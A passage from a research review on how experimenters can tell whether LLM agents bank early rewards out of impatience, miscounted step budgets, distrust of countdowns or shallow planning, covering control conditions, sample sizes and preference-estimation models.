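Experimenters can test whether an agent's belief about its remaining steps drives its choice by displaying a number that differs from the enforced limit. If every run enforces six steps, but the agent banks when the display shows three and waits when it shows twelve, the displayed number must be responsible. If the display makes no difference, the agent may be impatient, may plan too shallowly or may not believe the display. Experimenters can often avoid a false display. The agent makes its first choice before the harness enforces anything, so they can give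 some runs three steps and others twelve, display the true limit in each, and compare only the first choices. They need a mismatch only to study the rest of the run, as in Cognition's workaround with the larger context window.

The instruction to maximize the total should add that points count the same whenever they arrive. If the agent then waits, it could evidently count and plan well enough, and it may have chosen differently before because it was impatient or unsure what the user wanted. An impatient agent can obey the instruction in this task and remain impatient in others. If the agent still banks its points, a wrong belief or shallow planning becomes more likely, although it may have ignored the instruction.

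The instruction works well combined with the countdown. B and C respond to the countdown, A to the instruction, and D to neither. An agent that is both impatient and mistaken about the limit may wait only when given both.

### The same payoffs as a single choice

A model making a single choice between two payments doesn't need to count steps or plan a rebuild. Mazyaki and colleagues used eight such choices. The later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks, while the payment in one week fell from 20 cents to 13 cents, a cent at a time. A model that accepts 17 cents in one week but refuses 16 has a discount factor between about 0.93 and 0.95 per week.

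An experimenter could build a similar list for the rebuild by offering a choice between a guaranteed 16 points after four steps and smaller and smaller immediate rewards. A would still take 7 points now but would refuse 6. The other three agents would wait for the 16 points even if offered 15 now. This control separates A from D, which the countdown can't do. It assumes that D has trouble only with working out where its actions lead, and can compare two rewards once they are stated.

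An agent that takes the 16 points in the single choice but banks during the task may have lost count, feared a cut-off or planned too shallowly, or its preferences may differ between the two settings. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated three models' preferences from one-off choices and from games of up to five rounds. All three models gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the one-off choices, but almost none in the games. These preferences concerned other players rather than time, and the payoffs differed between the settings, but the result suggests that questionnaire answers may be a poor standard for judging behaviour in a task. The single choice should therefore use the same points, wording and consequences as the task.

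### Questions that change the answer

Asking an agent how many steps remain may prompt it to count, which would correct the fault the question was meant to detect. In the job negotiation, telling GPT-4.1 to work out the remaining time before each message raised the share of deals it closed from 43.3% to 55.7%. But when Sehgal and colleagues stopped counting speaking time against the deadline, the same instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's share from between 95% and 98% to 21%, 52% and 60%, depending on the deadline. The extra reasoning may have used up time, or the instruction's formula may have misled the agent, since it still assumed that speech took time.

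Even a question unrelated to the limit can affect patience. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which children choose between one treat now and two later. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could eat a marshmallow for one point at any minute or wait about 20 simulated minutes for two points. The harness told them how many minutes had passed. Some agents had to ask themselves questions before each choice, while others could choose whether to. Requiring the questions raised the odds of eating in any given minute by 42%, although the researchers had expected it to help agents wait.

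About 24% of the 19,200 agents ate early, but that figure poorly measures the model's own patience because many agents had instructions to act as a child or to crave sweets. Nearly all waited when the researchers removed both the ages and the cravings from the prompts.

An experimenter can keep a question from affecting the agent's choice by copying the run just before the decision, asking the question in one copy and letting the other continue without it. *BAGEN* did something similar by asking for forecasts on recorded runs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked for a model's belief and its decision in separate context windows. They point out that this avoids a familiar problem in experiments with people, where asking about beliefs can change later choices.

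The copy's answer may still have little to do with what guides the choice. Yamin and colleagues propose two tests. If a stated belief summarizes all of the model's information, the model's decisions should contain no further information about the truth. The decisions should also shift in a consistent direction as the stated belief changes. In medical diagnosis tasks, models' decisions did contain information that their stated beliefs left out, though not much in the strongest models. The first test could also be applied to budgets. If an agent always puts its chance of having four steps at 50% but banks more often when few steps really remain, it must be using information about the limit that its answer omits.

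Other evidence suggests that stated beliefs are useful, at least in capable models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. A single inferred degree of belief predicted the most capable models' answers well, and the probabilities they stated were fairly good measures of it. Weaker models were much less consistent.

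When to ask an agent about its beliefs also matters. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs changed as it reasoned, which is a reason to ask late. But an agent may have chosen its action well before it finishes reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, as it reasoned about its next move in a grid with walls and a locked door. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. Asking separate copies at several points would show whether the belief came before the decision or changed only afterwards.

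A correct answer followed by a short-sighted choice doesn't prove impatience. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved that way. An agent could likewise know that six steps remain but not use that knowledge when it chooses. If the same agent also takes 10 points in the single choice, impatience is a much better explanation.

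### Countdowns that cause haste

A countdown gives the agent a number, but it also adds text to the prompt and draws attention to the limit. An agent that hurries whenever it sees a falling number would bank what it had even if the number were high. Because correct information had failed to make it wait, an experimenter would mistake an agent that loses count for an impatient one. Two results suggest this could happen. Sonnet 4.5 rushed even though it automatically received updates on its remaining context, and the negotiating agents settled more often after a plea for urgency than with an exact countdown.

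One test compares a countdown from six with one from sixty. If the agent banks equally often with both, and more often than with no display, the display itself is probably causing haste. This works only if the agent sometimes waits when there is no display, since an agent that always banks can't bank more often. Another option is to state the limit once and then show the number of steps used, which gives the same information without a falling number.

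Adding any text can also change the result. In the repair experiment by Nabi and colleagues, an unrelated sentence helped more than stating the enforced limit did. If the researchers had compared the stated limit only with an unchanged prompt, the agent would have seemed to benefit from knowing its budget. They tried only one unrelated sentence, which described the task as part of a batch of automated evaluations, so the mention of evaluation may have had an effect. The agent repaired 58.0% of programs when it received a countdown on every turn and 58.7% when it received an equally frequent message about a log entry.

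The Budget Tracker experiments by Liu and colleagues had no such control. In one, agents with a limit of 50 tool calls handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop. They used fewer than seven calls on average with or without the tracker, but they succeeded 63.2% of the time with it and 59.0% without it. The count itself can hardly explain this difference when the limit was so far away, but the tracker's advice, the additional text or chance could.

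A reminder that repeats the limit without counting down helps to separate forgetting from miscounting. In the job negotiation, repeating the total time on every turn raised GPT-4.1's share of closed deals from 40.0% to 47.3%, while the countdown raised it to 68.0%. So about a quarter of the countdown's benefit might come from being reminded of the limit. GPT-5-mini's share was 19.0% with neither, 16.3% with the reminder and 28.0% with the countdown.

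An agent may also doubt the countdown. If C doesn't believe the guarantee, it keeps banking and looks like A. The experimenter can check by asking a copy of the agent, after the guarantee, how likely the run is to last four more steps. If the copy still answers 41%, the guarantee didn't convince it, and the agent's choice is not evidence of impatience. Including records of several earlier runs in which the countdown was accurate might make the guarantee more credible.

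### A habit that looks like shallow planning

Training may have given a model a habit of finishing quickly. Such an agent could bank in every version of the choice, as D does, even if it can plan far ahead. The competence check provides some evidence, since an agent with this habit should do well on a long task that offers no early exit. But D might also complete the rebuild if assigned it, so the check needs some problems that an agent can solve only by looking ahead.

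The experimenter could also make waiting take less writing than banking. Suppose the harness carries out the rebuild if the agent replies "wait", while banking requires a long handover note in the same step. An agent that tends to write little should now wait more often. D should still bank, because only banking brings points within one step. An agent that tends to end the run as soon as possible would also bank, so the experimenter could add a version in which the run continues after banking.

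Experimenters can also try their tests on agents whose motives they know. They could tell one agent to discount by a factor of 0.8 per step, give another a false count, warn a third about a 20% risk and tell a fourth to consider only its next step. If the tests can't identify these agents, they won't identify an unknown one. Abels and colleagues checked their estimates this way by telling agents how much to care about their own payoff, other players and the environment. An agent that follows such instructions may still differ from one with the preference built in. Changing a model's internal activations may be an alternative, since Rios-Sialer and colleagues were able to make a model's choices more or less patient that way.

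### How many runs a comparison needs

Language models don't always make the same choice in the same situation. If an agent departs from its usual choice 10% of the time, one run each of the original choice and its three variations gives the right pattern 66% of the time. Taking the majority choice from five runs of each raises this to about 97%, provided the departures are independent.

Detecting smaller changes takes many more runs. Suppose an agent without a countdown banks in half of its runs. The table gives the approximate number of runs each condition needs for an 80% chance of detecting the countdown's effect at the 5% significance level, assuming independent runs.

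| Share that bank with the countdown | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 20% | 39 |
| 30% | 93 |
| 40% | 388 |

Testing whether one change alters the effect of another takes even more runs. An experimenter would need nearly 800 runs in each of four conditions to detect a ten-point difference between the countdown's effect with the instruction to maximize the total and its effect without that instruction.

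Using the same tasks in every condition makes a comparison more precise. Nabi and colleagues ran each program four times in every condition, and their main comparison had a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. It would have been nearly 6 with unrelated tasks in each condition, because most of the variation was between programs rather than between runs of the same program. Repeating one task hundreds of times reveals little about other tasks. Abels and colleagues combined repetition with variety by running 100 scenarios ten times each and another 400 once each.

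Small samples can mislead. In an early test on 18 programs with a tight limit, Nabi and colleagues found that stating the limit seemed to help by 7.4 percentage points, a difference of four runs out of 54. The benefit disappeared in a follow-up with 408 runs per condition on a larger set of programs.

Sample size matters just as much when an experimenter wants to show that a change had no effect, as with A and the countdown, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. Nabi and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of less than ten points was too small to matter. Their estimate for stating the ordinary limit ranged from 6.2 points worse than the unrelated sentence to 0.7 points better, so they could rule out an effect of ten points or more in either direction.

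Researchers should also run all the conditions during the same period. With the countdown, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 32% of deals in the original negotiation experiment but only 23% to 24% in batches from May 2026. Sehgal and colleagues therefore compared each new condition only with controls from the same batch. Comparing new results with the old baseline could have made a change in the model or the service look like an effect of the prompt.

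### What no study has combined

Researchers have used most of these controls, but in separate studies. Sehgal and colleagues come closest to a full set, with a countdown, a reminder, a plea for urgency, an instruction to track time and a competence check. They did not ask how much time the agents believed was left. In every condition, their prompts told agents to maximize their points, so the effect of that instruction is unknown.

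Nabi and colleagues controlled for added text, but their agents had no smaller reward they could take early, and the study did not ask what the agents believed. The agents in *BAGEN* forecast their remaining costs but did not have to act on the forecasts. Mazyaki and colleagues offered sooner and later payments, but not as part of a task. Okcu and colleagues measured beliefs and choices together, but the beliefs were about the agent's position and surroundings, not its remaining steps.

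No published study appears to have combined three tests using one delayed reward: asking copied runs how much budget remains, comparing a countdown with unrelated text, and offering the same payoffs as a single choice. None appears to have independently varied a countdown and an instruction to maximize the total, either. Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on rounds, which an agent can count exactly.

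The rebuild would suit such an experiment. Each agent would see either a countdown or a neutral line of similar length, with or without the instruction to maximize its total. The agent in a copy of each run would answer the question about remaining steps, and the agent in a fresh run would make the single choice. About 400 runs in each of the four conditions would be enough to detect a ten-point effect of the countdown or the instruction. Each run could end as soon as the agent had chosen.

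## Inferring preferences and planning limits from choices

With a few controlled comparisons, an experimenter can identify an agent's problem from its pattern of choices, as with the four agents that banked 10 points. In most records of agents' behaviour, however, rewards, delays and limits all vary at once. A statistical model can be used to estimate several causes together from such records. Researchers use it to calculate how likely the recorded choices would be for an agent with a given discount factor, planning depth and so on, then choose the values that fit best. This method can only detect causes included in the model, and the most relevant model so far doesn't include losing count.

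### A model with both preferences and mistakes

That model is the Preference-Behavior Model of Abels and colleagues, who wanted to know what language models value when their interests conflict with others'. They tested three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in games against a scripted partner whose rule the agent knew.

In each round, both players receive 10 tokens and choose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, they contribute that many tokens to a common fund. Each token returns less than one token to the contributor but also pays the partner. In the collective-risk game, both may lose part of what they kept if their contributions fall short of a threshold. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Each game lasts one to five rounds, and the agent learns how many in the first message.

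The model assumes that an agent in situation *s* gives each action *a* the value

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [Δ*U* + δ × *V*(*s*′)].

Here Δ*U* is the change in the agent's utility during the current round, δ is the discount factor, *s*′ is the situation in the next round, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of the best action there, calculated in the same way. *V* is zero once the game ends. The average covers chance events, such as whether a loss occurs. An agent that plans only one step ahead ignores the second term and values each action at the average of Δ*U*.

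The probability that the agent chooses action *a* is then

*P*(*a*) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × *P*_full(*a*) + ω × *P*_one(*a*)] + ε / *m*.

The agent plans one step ahead with probability ω and otherwise to the end of the game. *P*_full and *P*_one are its chances of choosing *a* in those two cases. With probability ε it has a lapse and picks at random among the *m* available actions. Two more parameters are inside *P*_full and *P*_one, which are proportional to

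exp(β × value of *a* + *b* × *R*).

The precision β measures how reliably the agent picks the action with the higher value. *R* is 1 if *a* repeats the agent's previous action and 0 otherwise, so a positive *b* means the agent has a habit of repeating actions.

Suppose a token contributed to the fund returns 0.6 tokens to the agent and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies whatever the agent contributed in the previous round. An agent that cares only about its own earnings loses 0.4 tokens now by contributing one, and gains 0.8 in the next round. With a discount factor of δ per round, the contribution is worth −0.4 + 0.8δ, which is positive if δ is above 0.5. A one-step planner counts only the loss of 0.4 and contributes nothing.

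One-step planning gives the same values as a discount factor of zero, but the two parameters have different effects when the returns vary. An agent with δ at 0.5 is indifferent in this example, but contributes more often if the return rises. An otherwise patient agent with ω at 0.5 contributes about half the time in both cases, because half the time it doesn't consider the next round.

### What the fitted model tells us

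Abels and colleagues report no estimates of δ or ω, so we can't tell from the study how patient the three models were. The games may provide little information about either parameter. If the five game lengths are equally common, a third of all decisions fall in a last round, where there is no future to discount. And if the partner always contributes the same amount, a contribution in the first two games has no effect on later earnings.

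When the choices contain no information, the estimate reflects the prior, the range of values the researchers considered plausible beforehand. Their priors favour patient, far-sighted agents, but have medians of about 0.84 for δ and 0.16 for ω. An estimate near those medians could therefore mean that the games failed to measure anything.

To test whether the model needs to allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed nearly perfect planning and estimated only the preferences. This version predicted choices in new scenarios less well, but it removed discounting, one-step planning, repetition, lapses and most of the randomness together. The full model's better predictions could therefore come entirely from allowing some randomness. No published comparison removes discounting or one-step planning alone.

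The gap between one-off choices and play in the games, by contrast, isn't a planning problem. It affected the weight agents gave to the environment as well as to a partner's payoff. Abels and colleagues used the one-off choices to predict what agents would do in the last round of each game. In all three games, all three models kept more for themselves than predicted. Neither discounting nor shallow planning can affect a last-round choice. Losing count of the rounds is also an unlikely explanation, since an agent that expected another round would usually have had more reason to cooperate.

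### How a wrong count becomes a wrong preference

The model assumes the agent knows how many rounds remain. That is a fair assumption for a game of at most five rounds when the agent has read how long the game is, but a poor one for a repair job with a limit of 200 steps.

The public goods example shows what happens if the assumption is false. Suppose a patient, selfish agent wrongly believes that it is in the last round. It contributes nothing, and the fitted model will show a δ below 0.5 or planning only one step ahead. Now suppose the agent is in the last round but expects another. It contributes, hoping the partner will copy it. Planning can't explain a costly contribution in a last round, so the model can fit it only as a lapse, a habit of repeating the last move, or generosity. If it is fitted as generosity, the estimates will show the agent giving the partner more than a third of the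 weight it places on earnings. Abels and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that wrong expectations about a partner could distort the estimated preferences.

One remedy is to add a parameter for the agent's count. If the agent knows its limit but miscounts the steps it has used, then

believed steps left = limit − λ × steps used,

where λ is 1 for an accurate agent and above 1 for an agent that overcounts. The model then calculates the value of each action using the believed number of steps instead of the true one. With a λ of 1.125, an agent that has used 24 of 30 steps believes it has used 27, so it thinks that three remain when there are really six.

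To estimate λ, the experimenter needs runs with the same number of steps left but different numbers of steps used. In the rebuild example, an agent could choose between 10 points now and 16 points in four steps, either after using 4 of 10 steps or after using 24 of 30. Six steps remain in both runs. An agent with a λ of 1.125 estimates that it has 5.5 steps left in the 10-step run, so it waits, but only 3 in the 30-step run, so it banks the 10 points. An agent that counts steps accurately and has a discount factor of 0.8 banks in both.

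If equal numbers of these short and long runs were pooled, the data would show a patient agent banking half the time. A model without λ could fit this rate equally well with a discount factor of about 0.889, which makes the agent indifferent, or with full patience and an ω of 0.5, but both explanations would be wrong.

Varying the reward helps to estimate λ and δ together. An agent with a λ of 1.125 and a δ of 0.8 banks in both the short and long runs when the rebuild earns 16 points. When the rebuild earns 30, the agent waits in the short run but still banks in the long one. Researchers can therefore infer the miscount from how the agent's choice changes with the length of the history, and its impatience from how the choice changes with the size of the reward.

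A model may also recall or plan less well when its history is long, so some of the long runs should include a countdown. If the agent still banks in those runs, the long history itself may be the problem. Asking the agent in copied runs how many steps remain would give a second, more direct measure of λ.

A single λ describes an agent that always miscounts by the same proportion. If the error varies between runs, the model can average the choice probabilities over the possible counts. An agent that is unsure of its count needs a different calculation, because it averages the values before it chooses. If it gives itself a 50% chance of having enough steps, it values the 16-point rebuild at 8 points and nearly always banks. An agent that is always certain of its count, but right in only half of its runs, banks only half the time.

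The extra parameter can't separate impatience from fear of being cut off, so the experiment still needs a guarantee against cut-off that the agent trusts. Before using such a model on real agents, researchers should also simulate choices with known values of δ, ω and λ and check that the model recovers them.

### Agents that don't look ahead

Agents can make short-sighted choices even when there is no budget to track. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that a language model reasoning step by step tends to choose whichever next step looks best, without working out its later consequences. This differs from noisy foresight, in which the agent considers later results but estimates them badly.

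They tested the idea on questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of linked facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Each network contained a path to the answer, and every move had a predictable result. The model and the way of scoring moves stayed the same while the researchers compared four ways of choosing:

- *Single step* takes the move with the best immediate score.
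- *Beam search* keeps several of the best-scoring partial paths.
- *Lookahead* simulates a short way ahead before choosing.
- *FLARE*, the researchers' own method, simulates many possible continuations, usually three moves deep. It uses their results to revise the value of the first move, makes only that move and then plans again.

The networks contained "myopic traps", moves that scored well immediately but led away from the answer. The last column of the table gives accuracy on CWQ, a set of complex questions, averaged over several models and two agent designs.

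| Method | Fell into a trap at the first move | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Correct on CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The first move mattered most. When Wang and colleagues forced a correct first move, single step, beam search and lookahead performed equally well, and when they forced a trap, all three failed. Beam search fell into more traps than single step did, even though it considers more options. They also prove that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case, however many partial paths the agent keeps, and that looking one step further is enough to avoid this in some environments.

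This is good evidence that shallow planning alone can produce short-sighted choices. No budget was running out, and the same model avoided most of the traps once software worked out the consequences. A fixed preference for early rewards would not explain that change.

However, the harness imposed each method. The 55.6% comes from agents that had to choose one step at a time. It doesn't show how often agents would choose that way if they were free to plan differently, so it isn't an estimate of ω. The models were also old, with Llama 3.1 8B as the default and GPT-4o among the strongest. Current models reason for much longer before acting and may look ahead without being made to.

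Training may also reduce the need for outside planning. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, a standard agent succeeded 61.3% of the time and FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A model that reasoned before acting and was trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without added search.

### Measuring patience when there is nothing to count

Studies of time preference in language models mostly avoid the tracking problem by stating every delay, but they have weaknesses of their own.

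The price lists that Mazyaki and colleagues gave to twelve models didn't require them to track steps, deadlines or budgets. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini shifted strongly towards later payments when told to be future-oriented rather than present-oriented. GPT-4o shifted towards earlier payments. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer whatever the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied widely. The researchers could calculate a discount factor from any of these answers, but for most of the models it probably doesn't measure a preference.

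Rios-Sialer and colleagues also stated all the delays. On their questionnaire, the models were more patient than people, with discount rates three to eight times lower. Reasoning before answering made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient, so the amount of reasoning can change the estimate.

To test whether models respect a deadline, 960 questions asked them to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In some questions, the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the first option could meet the deadline. Qwen3-4B chose the option that would arrive too late about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models, only Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and two versions of GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with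 a simple rule that failed for longer deadlines. A model can therefore fail to use a deadline that it has just read, and an observer who overlooked the deadline would mistake this failure for patience.

Inferring patience from a series of decisions is harder. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard economic model of job search. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and an offer of a permanent job at some wage, and can accept the offer or wait for a better one. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage a language model accepts implies a discount factor.

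This task didn't require tracking either, because each offer came in a separate prompt that stated the benefit, the usual range of wages and the daily chance of dying. But the model had to work out the value of waiting, and the instructions told it to maximize lifetime income. The estimated discount factors mostly averaged between 0.2 and 0.8 per day. Even at 0.8, a payment ten days away is worth about 11% of its face value. A person who discounted the future that heavily would be extraordinarily impatient.

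The estimates may not measure patience. For the same model and wording, their standard deviation across scenarios was typically 0.2 to 0.3. Describing the task as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the estimate by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. A higher risk of dying should make a worker accept lower wages, because waiting is worth less. In seven of eight models, the lowest acceptable wage did not clearly change with the risk, and in OLMo 2 it rose.

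A rule of thumb could produce similar results. Leaving aside the risk of dying, a worker with discount factor δ should accept any wage above the value of *w* that satisfies

*w* − *b* = δ / (1 − δ) × *G*,

where *b* is the benefit and *G* is the average amount by which an offer exceeds *w*, counting lower offers as zero. Suppose offers average 200 with a standard deviation of 20, and a model simply accepts any above-average offer. *G* is then about 8. With a benefit of 180, the model appears to have a discount factor of 0.71. With a benefit of 190, the same rule implies 0.56. The model would seem to have become less patient, although it never weighed the present against the future. Cook and colleagues suspected that models' knowledge of this well-known problem also affected their answers, which was one reason for rewording it.

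### Why choices alone can't settle it

Adding parameters can't completely remove the ambiguity. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an observer trying to infer what a person wants from what the person does. They describe the person by a reward function and a planner, any rule that turns rewards into actions. If the observer makes no assumptions about the planner, every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour.

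The proof works because, for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the rewards are. An agent that always banks might have a planner that banks regardless of whether the agent wants the 16 points or nothing at all. It might instead value banking for its own sake and choose whatever is most rewarding right now, or dislike banking and always do what it likes least. The observer in the proof already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching it for longer wouldn't help.

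Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the strange ones, because the strange ones are among the simplest. They need little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of someone's goals and biases is complicated. For any sensible account, there is also one of about the same complexity in which the agent has the opposite goals and pursues them as badly as possible. This part of the argument is less formal than the first, since how simple an explanation is depends on the programming language used to describe it.

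Inference is still possible despite this result, but observers need assumptions that don't come from the behaviour itself, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They cite work by Evans and colleagues that estimates people's preferences together with myopic planning and hyperbolic discounting. The method works because the researchers consider only a short list of possible planners.

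An observer of the agent with the rebuild might assume that it values points, that a countdown changes its beliefs but not its preferences, and that it plans either one step ahead or to the end. Under those assumptions, the experiments with countdowns, rewards and delays can distinguish most of the explanations.

Researchers can partly check such assumptions by assigning agents their priorities and comparing these with the estimated weights. In the three games of Abels and colleagues, the estimated weights correlated strongly with the assigned priorities (0.87 to 0.92). Agents instructed to care only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1, but their average was 0.985 in the collective-risk game and 0.423 in the common-pool game. The agents may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game, or the model may have estimated their weights incorrectly.

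Developers don't always need such assumptions. If adding a countdown to a copy of a run makes the agent wait, the countdown helps in that situation, whichever account of the agent's goals is correct. Estimating the agent's patience still depends on them, but researchers can at least fit the same choices with and without a parameter for miscounting. If the estimated discount factor rises from 0.89 to nearly 1 when they add that parameter, the agent's apparent impatience depended on the assumption that it counted correctly.
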